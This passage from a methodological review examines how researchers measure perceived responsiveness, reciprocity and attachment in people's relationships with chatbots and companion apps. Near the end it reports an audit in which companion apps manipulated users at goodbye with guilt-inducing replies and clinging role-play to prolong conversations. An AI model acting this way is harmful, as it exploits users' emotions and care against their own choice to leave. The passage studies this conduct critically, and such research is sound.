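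Reis and Shaver give more weight to how someone interprets a response than to what that person disclosed or how the listener actually responded. Suppose a man tells a friend that he is afraid of becoming a father, and she replies that she was frightened too. He will feel closer to her if he takes this as understanding, but not if he thinks she is changing the subject to herself.

This emphasis makes the model easy to apply to chatbots, but at least one step requires a listener with reactions of its own.

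| Step | Evidence available in a chatbot study | Does it need a partner with its own reactions? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker reveals something personal | The user's messages and the user's account of how personal they were | No |
| The listener responds | The chatbot's replies | Not for suitable wording, but yes for sharing a real feeling or memory |
| The speaker feels understood, validated and cared for | A responsiveness questionnaire | No |
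| The speaker feels closer | A closeness measure, such as the overlapping circles | No |
| The two swap roles, and the listener also comes to feel understood | No direct equivalent | Yes |

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with students who filled in a short record after their social interactions for one or two weeks. Students felt more intimacy in interactions where they reported that they and the other person had disclosed more, and perceived responsiveness explained part of this association. Disclosing emotions was more strongly associated with intimacy than disclosing facts.

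In *The Interpersonal Process Model of Intimacy in Marriage*, Laurenceau, Barrett and Rovine later found a similar pattern in 96 married couples. Husbands and wives kept separate diaries for 42 evenings, but the score for a partner's disclosure was still the respondent's own rating of how much their spouse had revealed. A researcher could repeat that part of the study almost unchanged with chatbot users, but would have no second diary to show whether the listener also felt understood that evening.

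### Scales for perceived responsiveness

The Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale has 18 items about how much another person understands and values the respondent. In *Users' Attachment Styles and ChatGPT Interaction*, Hsieh and Oh (2024) gave it to 322 ChatGPT users and asked them what ChatGPT was to them. About 37% gave a human-like description, such as a friend or teacher, and the rest described something more like a machine. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of a human-like description by 0.61%, so a difference of 50 points would raise them by about 36%.

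The association could run in either direction. Feeling understood may lead someone to think of ChatGPT as a friend, but someone who already thinks of it that way may see more understanding in its replies. Participants mainly valued ChatGPT for its speed and knowledge, so some high scores may only mean that it answered their questions well.

A newer instrument, the Perceived Responsiveness and Insensitivity scale, gives researchers more control over what respondents have in mind, because the researcher fills in the target's name and chooses a time frame, such as the past two weeks or a conversation that has just ended. *Toward an optimized measure of perceived partner responsiveness* (2021) reports that the developers began by giving 2,334 people 246 items from 19 existing measures. *PRI Handout* (Crasta, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) lists the 16 items in the final version. Eight describe responsiveness,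 such as "[Target] really listened to me", and eight describe insensitivity, such as "[Target] dismissed my concerns too easily". Respondents answer from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The developers validated the scale for partners, friends and relatives, but not for chatbots.

Researchers should keep the two halves separate, as Crasta and colleagues recommend. For clinical use, therapists can combine them into a total out of 80:

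total = responsiveness + (40 − insensitivity)

A chatbot that scores 32 for responsiveness and 4 for insensitivity gets a total of 68. A chatbot that praises everything the user writes but often misses the point might score 40 for responsiveness and 12 for insensitivity, which gives the same total.

As with Banks's scale, some items, such as "[Target] was responsive to my needs", could also describe a chatbot used for ordinary work. A researcher can avoid this by asking about a particular conversation in which the user shared something personal. Answers to other items depend on how literally people read them. Users can easily agree that a chatbot "seemed interested", but "tried to see where I was coming from" implies an intention that some users will not attribute to software.

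None of the 16 items mentions affection or caring directly, and caring is the part of the model that chatbot users are most likely to doubt. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation. Most thought it differed from human empathy mainly in sharing the other person's feelings and caring about that person. But they did not dismiss it altogether, because they judged what the chatbot expressed separately from what went on inside it.

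Smith and colleagues describe a similar "dual consciousness" among Replika users, who feel a connection while knowing that the chatbot can't truly care for them. A single item such as "I feel cared for" can't measure the two separately. Researchers could instead ask how far users agree that "[Name] responds in a caring way" and that "[Name] really cares about me". People should usually give similar answers to both items about a friend. A large gap for a chatbot would show that users value its behaviour without believing that it really cares.

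### Experiments on warmth and self-disclosure

In the first experiment of *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), 163 people chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked with a warm, a factual or a default version of a chatbot. The warm version produced more closeness and perceived empathy than the other two. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that the default version performed much like the factual one. A chatbot's instructions can therefore change its responsiveness score even when the underlying model stays the same, so researchers should report the instructions where possible.

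In the second experiment, 158 people answered either small-talk questions or deeply personal ones. The deeper questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it, as the intimacy model predicts. The deeper questions increased closeness only through these steps.

The evidence for the later steps is weaker, because Telari and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's style and the type of questions, but not how much people disclosed or how responsive they found the chatbot. An unusually sociable participant might score high on disclosure, responsiveness and closeness for that reason alone. Dolan also notes that the participants were mostly young Italian adults and that each had only one short conversation.

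In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared a warm chatbot style with one that stated the chatbot's limits. They showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 two transcripts in which a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it explained that AI has no feelings and gave more general advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the adolescents rated emotional closeness at an average of 3.62 for the warm chatbot and 2.83 for the other, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also rated the warm one higher on helpfulness (4.29 against 3.88), although Kim and colleagues describe the two as similarly helpful.

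This experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the reminder about feelings, because the tone and the amount of reassurance also changed. A better test would compare the same warm reply with and without the reminder. The adolescents were also judging someone else's conversation, so they rated how responsive the chatbot looked, which may differ from how understood they would feel themselves.

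A chatbot can also "disclose" something about itself. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discussed a source of stress with a chatbot. Their stress fell more when the chatbot both validated them and disclosed something about itself than when it did only one of these.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 492 students in total, in which each participant exchanged written answers to a series of questions with a partner. Six real students had written some of the partners' answers, and Google's PaLM 2, an older language model, had written the rest as six fictional students. When the questions were personal and participants believed that every partner was human, they felt closer to the fictional students (4.48 on a nine-picture version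 of the overlapping circles) than to the real ones (3.85). After small talk, the difference was not significant.

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the result to self-disclosure, which they measured with software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. The fictional students averaged 38 on this index and the real ones 32, and participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (*r* = 0.24). But this comparison included only 12 partners, and the fictional students may have differed from the real ones in other ways, such as how fluently they wrote. The index also doesn't distinguish real memories from invented ones.

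### The same reply labelled human or AI

Researchers can show people the same text with different labels to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of knowing who wrote it. Results before 2025 were mixed. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes an early study in which AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard. *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn) reports a study in which 801 people shared good news with a partner. Participants' feelings were affected by how supportive the partner was, but not by whether they believed it was human.

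The largest set of experiments since then supports a label effect. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by an AI, which some believed came from a person. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did. The effect was mainly due to replies that emphasized sharing the participant's feelings and caring about the participant. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply also rated it lower.

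Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these experiments with a newer model and 272 participants. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. A difference of 0.34 means that, about 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person who believed a human had replied would give a higher rating than one who believed an AI had, so the label affects how people feel about a reply but does not determine it.

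Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much less evidence of a label effect. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice for someone whose relationship might be ending. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared answers from a chatbot and from physicians on an online forum, and found that both the label and the actual writer had large effects.

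| Study | What people judged | Effect of the label | Effect of the actual writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | A reply to their own experience | Higher empathy with a human label | Not tested, because an AI wrote every reply |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after an exchange of personal answers | 4.17 with a human label, 3.72 with an AI label | No significant difference overall |
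| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Advice for somebody else | No significant effect at the researchers' threshold | Quality of 4.02 for AI and 3.58 for humans |
| *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* | Empathy in medical answers | Higher empathy with a physician label | Empathy of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for physicians |

The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Festor and colleagues found that AI-written advice received an average quality rating of 3.91 when labelled correctly and 4.13 when labelled as human. This difference of about 0.2 standard deviations is similar to the one in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues. It was not significant partly because Festor and colleagues used a strict threshold of *p* < .01. The task may also matter, since people who judge advice for a stranger have less reason to care whether its author feels anything for them.

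The title of Kleinert and colleagues' paper says AI outperformed humans only when participants thought it was human. The published averages imply that closeness was about 3.7 for both human and AI partners when participants thought they were dealing with an AI. But the test of whether the label changed AI's advantage was not significant (*p* = .155), so "only" is stronger than the evidence allows.

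Part of the gap between ratings of a friend and a chatbot is likely to come from raters knowing which one is the chatbot. Hiding this information helps researchers explain a score, but it doesn't show how responsive a chatbot will seem in everyday use. Companion users normally know they are talking to software, and this knowledge is part of their experience, so hiding it would not necessarily make the comparison fairer.

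### Perceived and actual reciprocity

Kleinert and colleagues also provide a clear example of perceived reciprocity without actual reciprocity. Participants believed they were taking turns with a live partner, but both the human and the AI answers had been prepared before the experiment began, so no partner ever read what a participant wrote. Even so, participants felt closer to their partners by the end, including when a real student had written the answers. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded only six of 359 people for doubting that the exchange was live.

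Researchers can use a similar set-up to test a questionnaire. One group chats normally. In the other group, the same chatbot gives replies that fit the topic but ignore what the participant has just written. If the questionnaire is a good measure of responsiveness, scores should be much lower in the second group. If the two groups' scores are about the same, participants are probably rating the chatbot's general warmth.

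People often overestimate reciprocity in human relationships too. In a 2016 study, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked students in one class to rate their friendship with each classmate. The students expected nearly all the friendships they named to be mutual, but only about half were. One person's friendship score can therefore be high even when the other person doesn't consider them a friend, though researchers can discover this by asking both people.

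When they have both sets of answers, researchers often use the actor-partner model, which the psychologist David Kenny helped to develop:

own outcome = *a* × own score + *p* × partner's score

The actor effect, *a*, links a person's outcome to their own score, and the partner effect, *p*, links it to the other person's. Suppose the outcome is closeness and the score is perceived responsiveness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with *a* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.2. Nadia, the hypothetical user from earlier, rates her flatmate's responsiveness at 1. If the flatmate also rates Nadia's at 1, the model predicts closeness of 0.6 for Nadia. If the flatmate rates it at −1, the prediction falls to 0.2. One possible reason is that a flatmate who feels ignored will be less warm towards Nadia.

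A chatbot has no feeling of being understood to measure as the partner's score, so researchers can't estimate the partner effect, *p*, which is different from finding that it is zero. Giving every chatbot a partner score of 0 would treat them all as average partners, and any other fixed score would only shift every prediction by the same amount. Researchers could ask users how understood they think the chatbot feels, but this would measure another of the users' own perceptions, so its coefficient would be a second actor effect.

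The missing score can also distort comparisons with friends. If a researcher has answers from only one person in each friendship, and the two friends' scores correlate at *r*, that person's coefficient includes part of the partner effect:

one-sided coefficient = *a* + *pr*

With a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient for friends would be 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If chatbots had the same actor effect but no partner effect, their coefficient would be 0.4. The researcher might conclude that feeling understood matters less with a chatbot, when the difference comes from the partner effect in friendships. To avoid this, researchers need to survey both friends and report the actor effect (*a*) and partner effect (*p*) separately.

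### Chat logs and the chatbot's own answers

Chat logs are a useful substitute for one part of the missing evidence. Coders who have not seen the user's ratings can judge whether each reply addresses what the user said, gets the facts right and asks a relevant question. The researcher can then use their ratings in the model:

own outcome = *a* × own score + *b* × coded behaviour

The new coefficient, *b*, describes the link with how the chatbot responded, which is the second step of the intimacy model, not the effect of anything the chatbot felt. If coders rate messages between friends in the same way, the researcher can compare behaviour in the two kinds of relationship without assuming that chatbots have experiences.

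Researchers should be especially careful with measures of mutual disclosure. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 300,000 messages in which the text version of ChatGPT disclosed about as much as the participants did. But only the participants had a past to reveal, so similar disclosure scores alone do not establish reciprocity.

Asking the chatbot to complete the questionnaire about its user is less informative. PaLM 2 wrote answers for six different students in response to a single prompt, and it could presumably have rated their friendships too. A companion app may prompt its model to play a devoted partner, and the model's answer to "Does your user understand you?" could then depend more on that role than on anything the user did.

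A researcher can check what a chatbot's rating of the relationship depends on by rewording the question, changing the assigned personality and giving the chatbot a different user's conversations. If the rating changes with the personality but hardly changes with the conversations, it provides little evidence about the relationship. A rating that does change with the conversations may be useful in the same way as a coder's rating, but it would not establish that the chatbot felt understood.

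### What is missing from the exchange

Smith and colleagues argue that chatbot users miss out on the reward of being chosen. They cite an experiment in which participants spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The conversations with Replika had the most positive tone and emotions, but participants rated the human partners as more likable and more responsive.

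This result is a reason not to use the tone of a transcript as a measure of responsiveness. It also fits the argument about being chosen but doesn't test that argument directly, because the human partners may have given better replies. A stronger test would keep the replies the same and tell only some participants that their partner was free to end the conversation or choose someone else. If those participants liked the partner more, being chosen would be the likely reason.

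People's choices also differ from their ratings. In Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants imagined themselves in an emotional situation, then chose between a human and an AI reply, which were always accurately labeled. In the first three studies, they chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they received higher and thought more effort had gone into them.

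In the first study, the AI replies scored 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the third, which used carefully selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. Some of the advantage in the first study may therefore have come from comparing ChatGPT with untrained undergraduates. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who disliked AI contributed fewer ratings of it. Even with these limits, the studies show that a high responsiveness score does not mean people would rather talk to a chatbot. Researchers who want to measure that preference should offer participants a real choice.

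Sacrifice is also largely absent from relationships with chatbots. Visserman, Muise and colleagues (2022), in *Lightening the Load*, note that romantic partners regularly give up something they want when their needs conflict. People who see their partner as responsive tend to view these sacrifices more positively. A chatbot user may still give up sleep, for example, to comfort a character that says it is lonely. A questionnaire should therefore ask what the user gave up and why, because an item about "making sacrifices" would not distinguish this case from a sacrifice for a human partner.

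Giving support can also be good for the giver, and Smith and colleagues cite research linking it to lower mortality. Some Replika users describe their chatbots as having desires and needs. These users may feel helpful, which could be good for them even if the chatbot gains nothing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks for advice or one that only gives advice, then measuring whether they feel useful to others. The study should also measure any guilt that the chatbot's requests cause.

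Negotiation is easier to observe, because researchers can see in the chat log who gives way. Two friends who want to spend an evening differently have to compromise, postpone the plan or disappoint one of them. A user and a chatbot can disagree about how a story should continue. If the chatbot drops its objection whenever the user repeats a request, the user has not had to negotiate, even if they describe the story as a compromise. Researchers should count refusals under a company's safety rules separately, because these don't express a preference that the user could bargain over.

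### Mutual care and lopsided human relationships

Many users report mutual care. Banks's companionship scale includes it as an item, and some people with a chatbot partner describe a relationship in which both sides give. One could object, much as Danaher did, that dismissing these reports holds chatbots to a higher standard than people, since many friendships in the class Almaatouq studied were not mutual either.

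The objection is a good reason to take users' reports seriously as evidence about their experience. Believing that a chatbot cares may affect a user's mood, what they disclose and whether they return. But the friendships in the class show that one person's belief about reciprocity can be wrong, so researchers need the other person's answer too. These friendships are not evidence that actual reciprocity is unimportant.

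Some human relationships are also lopsided without being mistaken or worthless. A parent gives far more to a newborn than the baby can return, and a therapist listens to a client without expecting the same attention. These examples weaken any claim that a valuable relationship must be equal, but they differ from chatbot relationships in other ways. The baby has real needs, so the parent experiences caring for someone. The therapist could decline to take the client and has a life outside the sessions.

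Comparing chatbots with several kinds of human relationship, not only close friendships, would therefore be useful. Crasta and colleagues note that researchers have already used some responsiveness measures with therapists and doctors. A study could ask people to rate a chatbot, a close friend, a therapist or mentor, and someone they look after, with separate scores for feeling understood, giving support and being chosen. If people reported feeling understood by a chatbot but giving it little support, the relationship would resemble one with a therapist more than a friendship, which researchers could not see by comparing chatbots with friends alone.

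## Measuring attachment

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean either a bond with a particular figure or a person's general orientation toward closeness, and studies of chatbots often confuse the two. For example, someone can be very anxious about relationships but feel nothing for ChatGPT.

### The four markers of a bond

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why infants stay close to the people who look after them. Later researchers extended it to adult relationships, pets and even objects. De Freitas lists four markers of an attachment bond:

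- **Proximity maintenance** is a lasting wish to be physically or psychologically close to the figure.
- **Separation distress** is sadness, grief or longing when the figure is absent or lost.
- **Safe haven** means that the person turns to the figure for comfort when upset.
- **Secure base** means that the figure's support makes the person confident enough to explore and pursue goals.

A user who plays word games with a chatbot every evening, but would happily switch to another one tomorrow, has companionship without being attached to that chatbot.

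### Asking people whom they turn to

Chris Fraley and Keith Davis published the WHOTO questionnaire, short for "who to turn to", in 1997. It measures bonds by asking respondents to name the people who serve three functions for them: seeking proximity, safe haven and secure base. It has two questions for each function, such as "Who is the person you most like to spend time with?"

Yang and Oshio (2025) adapted the WHOTO for AI in a pilot study reported in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*. They asked 56 Chinese adults who had used AI whether it was one of the figures that served each attachment function for them.

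| Function | What participants were asked about AI | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity seeking | Whether it is among those they most like to spend time with | 23% |
| Proximity seeking | Whether it is among those they don't like to be away from | 45% |
| Safe haven | Whether it is among those they want to be with when upset | 20% |
| Safe haven | Whether it is among those they would count on for advice | 75% |
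| Secure base | Whether it is among those they would tell first about an achievement | 16% |
| Secure base | Whether it is among those they can always count on | 39% |

Yang and Oshio counted an attachment function as present if a participant said yes to either of its questions, and reported that 77% (43 people) used AI as a safe haven. Of these, 42 had said they would count on AI for advice, and only one qualified solely through the question about being upset. The result therefore mostly shows that people ask AI for advice, which they may also do with a search engine.

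Yang and Oshio's figure of 75% for secure base must contain an error. Of the 56 people, only 9 said yes to one question and 22 to the other, so even if no one said yes to both, the total would be 31, or 55%.

The new wording also made the questions easier to agree with, because "among those" allows any number of figures. Someone who has to name one person can't name both a partner and a chatbot. A stricter version would let respondents name anyone or anything, then ask them to rank their answers. The researcher could see whether respondents ever rank a chatbot first, and whether they do so for comfort or only for advice. The WHOTO also has no separate function for separation distress, so a researcher who wants all four markers has to add questions about it.

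### Measuring anxiety and avoidance

The Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire measures attachment orientation. The revised version has 36 items, half about anxiety and half about avoidance, and respondents rate each from 1 to 7. *Untangling Relational Ties* gives "I often worry that my partner will not want to stay with me" as an example of an anxiety item and "I don't feel comfortable opening up to romantic partners" as an example of an avoidance item. Researchers reverse the scores of some items, then average each half separately. People who score low on both are securely attached.

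Shorter versions also exist. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, used one with 12 items. *Attachment-related perceptions of life events* describes another with nine, in which the three anxiety items concern fear of being abandoned by other people.

Some researchers turn the anxiety and avoidance scores into types, which can mislead readers. Wang and colleagues split their 168 participants at the median of each score and labelled 56% of them anxious, with or without avoidance. A median split puts about half of any sample in the anxious group, even if everyone in it is fairly calm, so the percentage can't show that ChatGPT attracts anxious people.

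To measure orientation toward AI, Yang and Oshio developed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. They wrote 20 items, some adapted from questionnaires about people and pets and others based on what participants wrote about using AI. In a second pilot study, 63 people rated all 20. After factor analysis, seven items remained:

- **Anxiety** has four items, about needing shows of affection from AI to feel accepted, often asking it for intimacy and commitment, often asking it for more feeling and affection, and wishing that its feelings were as strong as one's own.
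- **Avoidance** has three items, about preferring not to show AI one's deep feelings, feeling uncomfortable opening up to it, and preferring not to be too close to it.

The formal study had 242 participants, and the two-factor model fitted their answers very well (CFI 0.992, RMSEA 0.028). The scores were less reliable than this fit might suggest, with an alpha of 0.69 for anxiety and 0.79 for avoidance. When 108 people answered again a month later, their new scores on each scale correlated with their earlier ones at 0.69. Part of the change could be real, since their use of AI may have changed in that time.

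### What "anxiety" toward an AI measures

Yang and Oshio define anxiety toward AI as a strong need for emotional reassurance from it and a fear of inadequate responses, but none of their four anxiety items directly mentions fear or worry. They thought people would seldom fear abandonment by an AI, and the factor analysis led them to drop an item about worrying over becoming dependent. The remaining items mostly measure how much affection a person wants from AI.

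A user who role-plays a romance every evening, often asks the character to declare its love, and goes to bed happy would score high on anxiety. Someone who panics whenever the app is offline but never asks it for affection would score low.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, provide evidence that the anxiety score partly reflects the strength of a bond. They gave the anxiety items and a new 20-item bonding inventory to Chinese AI users. Among the 474 who regarded AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative, the two scales correlated at 0.54. However, five of the inventory's items are about separation anxiety, which should correlate with genuine anxiety. A researcher could test the overlap by removing those items and checking whether the remaining 15 still correlate strongly with the anxiety score.

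Avoidance is also ambiguous. In human relationships, avoidant people keep their distance from someone who could be close to them, but a person who doesn't confide in ChatGPT may be worried about privacy or may see it only as a tool. The participants in Yang and Oshio's formal study averaged 3.95 on avoidance of AI and 2.91 on avoidance of people, as one would expect if many of them had no relationship with AI to avoid.

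A clearer anxiety scale would cover things that users can realistically fear, with items such as "I worry that an update will change [Name]" and "I worry that [Name] will stop caring about me". The first item is about a change to the product and the second is about rejection, so researchers should check that they measure the same kind of anxiety before averaging them. After a company has announced a major update, agreement with the first item may reflect knowledge of the update more than an anxious personality.

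Combining anxiety and avoidance into one "attachment" score can also give very different users the same result. *Beyond Overlap* reports a single alpha of 0.82 for all seven "AI attachment" items. If a researcher averages the items without reversing the avoidance ones, a user who scores 6 on anxiety and 2 on avoidance gets 4.3, and so does a user who scores 3 on anxiety and 6 on avoidance, although the first wants much more affection from AI and the second keeps it at a distance. Reversing the avoidance items would bring the score closer to measuring a wish for intimacy, but it would still not measure the four markers. The same confusion appears in *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, whose measure of emotional bonding with AI draws on the framework of Experiences in Close Relationships.

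### Two different AI Attachment Scales

Two research teams have each published a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, and the two scales have different factors. In *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025) developed one in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Cheng and Yu (2026) developed the other with samples of 531 and 375 people.

| Scale | Factors | Relation to the four markers |
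|---|---|---|
| AI Attachment Scale by Kasturiratna and Hartanto | Emotional closeness, social substitution, normative regard | Closeness is related to proximity, but no factor is specific to separation distress or a secure base |
| AI Attachment Scale by Cheng and Yu | Emotional support, separation distress, secure base | Support resembles a safe haven, and only proximity has no factor of its own |
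| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory by Chen and colleagues | Emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy | Separation distress has its own factor, and investment includes confiding in the AI |
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale by Yang and Oshio | Anxiety, avoidance | Meant to measure orientation, not the markers |

Cheng and Yu's factors are closer to attachment theory. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's scale covers a wider range of attitudes, including using AI in place of people and believing that it deserves moral consideration. Scales can also use the same factor name for different items, so a researcher should report the scale's authors, its items and a separate score for each factor. Otherwise a meta-analysis could average results for "AI attachment" from scales that measure different things.

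Including social substitution in an attachment score also makes some findings circular, as with the Replika scale that Rupprechter and colleagues criticized. If a study finds that people who are more attached to AI spend less time with friends, the researcher should repeat the analysis using only the measure of emotional closeness.

*Behaviour authors emotion*, a reanalysis of Kasturiratna and Hartanto's data, gives another reason to keep the factors separate. Among 301 American adults, lonelier people used AI more as a social substitute but did not feel closer to it. The reanalysis also suggested that closeness raises moral regard for AI while substitution lowers it. This second result is fragile because closeness and substitution overlapped heavily, and the negative relationship between substitution and moral regard appeared only after adjusting for closeness. The author had also argued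 that substitution comes before closeness, but withdrew that claim in August 2026 after a more careful analysis of data collected a week apart.

Chen and colleagues instead began by interviewing 52 people who had an emotional connection with a chatbot. They wrote items based on the interviews and tested them with 673 users. One factor, emotional realism, concerns the feeling that the connection is genuine, which many interviewees had while knowing that the AI was a program. Another factor, romantic intimacy, is more of a problem for general use. It supplies a quarter of the items, so someone with a deep platonic bond would get a lower total than someone with an equally deep romantic one.

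The inventory helps distinguish a bond from heavy use. Total scores correlated at 0.44 with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional, but only 0.27 with daily time spent talking to AI.

### Whether anxiety about people carries over to AI

Yang and Oshio found that anxiety toward people correlated only weakly with anxiety toward AI (0.17), and that avoidance toward people did not correlate with avoidance toward AI (0.00). The correlations would be stronger if people brought one general orientation to every relationship, since those who fear rejection by a partner would then also be anxious about AI.

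Measurement error makes the first correlation look weaker than it is. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives a rough correction:

0.17 ÷ √(0.69 × 0.77) ≈ 0.23

Even after the correction, anxiety toward people would account for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety toward AI. This may be partly because the items about people mention worry, while those about AI mention wanting affection. Giving the same participants closely matched items about people and AI would show whether the weak association reflects the wording or a real difference between the relationships. Research on pets has found a moderate association for anxiety and a weak one for avoidance, so attachment orientations carry over to some non-human figures.

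Anxiety about other people is also related to how someone uses chatbots, though not consistently. Wang and colleagues found that young adults with more anxiety about romantic partners were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT, trusted it more, and used more emotional words in their messages. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 Americans and found that anxious people were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people (*r* = 0.15 after adjusting for age group). But anxious people did not get more comfort from chatbots or use them more often.

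Cheng and Yu report much larger coefficients for attachment to AI, 0.44 for anxiety and −0.53 for avoidance. They describe this anxiety and avoidance as "AI attachment orientations", so the figures probably do not concern people's anxiety about partners or friends. A reader who missed this could take them as strong evidence that anxiety carries over from people to AI.

In chatbot studies, a questionnaire about romantic partners is most useful for testing whether chatbots affect anxious and secure people differently.

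### Why companion apps might be unusually strong attachment figures

De Freitas argues that people's relationships with companion apps are attachment relationships and that the apps are "hyper attachment objects", which provoke especially strong attachment. De Freitas bases this on the apps' combination of features. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but does not respond to a fan. A pet responds without judging but can't put its owner's feelings into words. A friend can, but is sometimes busy or critical. A companion app is available at any hour, responds, seems to understand, validates the user and does not appear to judge. It can also behave as if it has feelings and needs of its own.

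Only AI companions have all seven such features in De Freitas's table. The table reflects theoretical judgments and does not show that each feature strengthens attachment or that their effects add up. Constant availability might even weaken some forms of attachment. Yang and Oshio point out that a chatbot's predictability may reduce the fear of abandonment but also make the bond feel less authentic, because users know the chatbot is programmed to stay.

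Calling attachment "hyper" also requires a comparison. The evidence that companion apps provoke more attachment than other technologies is fairly good, but it does not show that they provoke more than people do. In the Replika survey described earlier, users felt closer to a family member than to Replika, and the survey had no separate rating for a human partner.

### Testing the argument marker by marker

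**Proximity.** De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day. Some kept it open while they worked, and others used it at lunch or before bed. These routines could reflect a wish to be close to the chatbot, but they could also be habits, like checking email before bed. It would be better evidence of attachment if users sought out the chatbot more when they were frightened or upset, and preferred it to another chatbot that was equally easy to open. Researchers could test this by combining chat logs with short mood surveys.

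**Separation distress.** Much of the evidence comes from updates that changed a companion (see the discussion of loss below). In interviews by Chen and colleagues, 33 of the 52 participants described negative reactions to an AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory. But the interviewers had asked how people would feel if their entire chat history disappeared, so some may have been imagining a loss rather than recalling one. Distress can also grow without the relationship improving. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found in a month-long trial that separation distress rose while participants' sense of being understood and connected fell.

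**Safe haven.** Experiments cited by De Freitas found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The comparison with a stranger supports the claim that chatbots can comfort people, but weakens the claim that this comfort shows attachment, because people aren't attached to a stranger they have just met. To show that a chatbot is a safe haven, a study has to find that people in distress choose it over other available sources of comfort, and that it calms them more than an unfamiliar chatbot giving similar replies.

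De Freitas calls the evidence that chatbots can serve as a secure base the most tentative. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university than students who did not. In a survey of American teenagers, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. In a 21-day randomized trial with 183 participants, a chatbot had no overall effect on social health compared with word games, but people who saw it as more human-like reported greater effects on their relationships with people.

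These results show at most that using a chatbot can affect the rest of someone's life. To be a secure base, the chatbot has to make the person explore more confidently *because* support is there if they need it. Rehearsing a conversation with a chatbot could build confidence just as rehearsing in front of a mirror could. An experiment could tell a random half of participants that their usual chatbot will be available afterwards, then offer everyone a choice between easy and difficult social tasks. If that half choose harder tasks, and an unfamiliar chatbot does not have the same effect, the result would be evidence that the usual chatbot acts as a secure base.

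### The wish to give care

Attachment theory also describes a caregiving system, which motivates people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. De Freitas argues that companion apps can "capture" this system by expressing distress when a user tries to leave. To leave, the user then has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who appears to need them.

The main evidence is an audit of how companion apps respond to goodbyes. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember?" In another, a character grabbed the user's wrist. According to De Freitas's main text, all five apps in the audit used manipulative tactics, but according to the note on the same study, five of six did. In experiments with the general public, such tactics kept people in the conversation longer.

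Staying longer after a guilt-inducing message does not prove that people wanted to care for the chatbot. They may have replied out of politeness, curiosity or irritation. In the original experiments, De Freitas and two colleagues linked the longer conversations to curiosity and anger. People with an established bond may react differently from people who have just met the character, so there is reason to test both groups.

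De Freitas makes two predictions that could support the caregiving explanation. One is that manipulative goodbyes should have a larger effect on people whose attachment has been strengthened experimentally, for example through personalization or repeated conversations. A simple model for the time a user stays after saying goodbye is:

time = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × tactic + *b*₂ × attachment + *b*₃ × tactic × attachment

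Here both variables are 0 or 1, depending on whether the chatbot uses the tactic and whether the user is in the high-attachment group. Attached users may stay longer after any goodbye, and *b*₂ measures this. The prediction is about *b*₃, which is three minutes if the tactic keeps attached users for four extra minutes and other users for one. The other prediction is that guilt and a sense of responsibility for the AI explain part of the link between using a companion app and seeing less of other people, even after adjusting for attachment.

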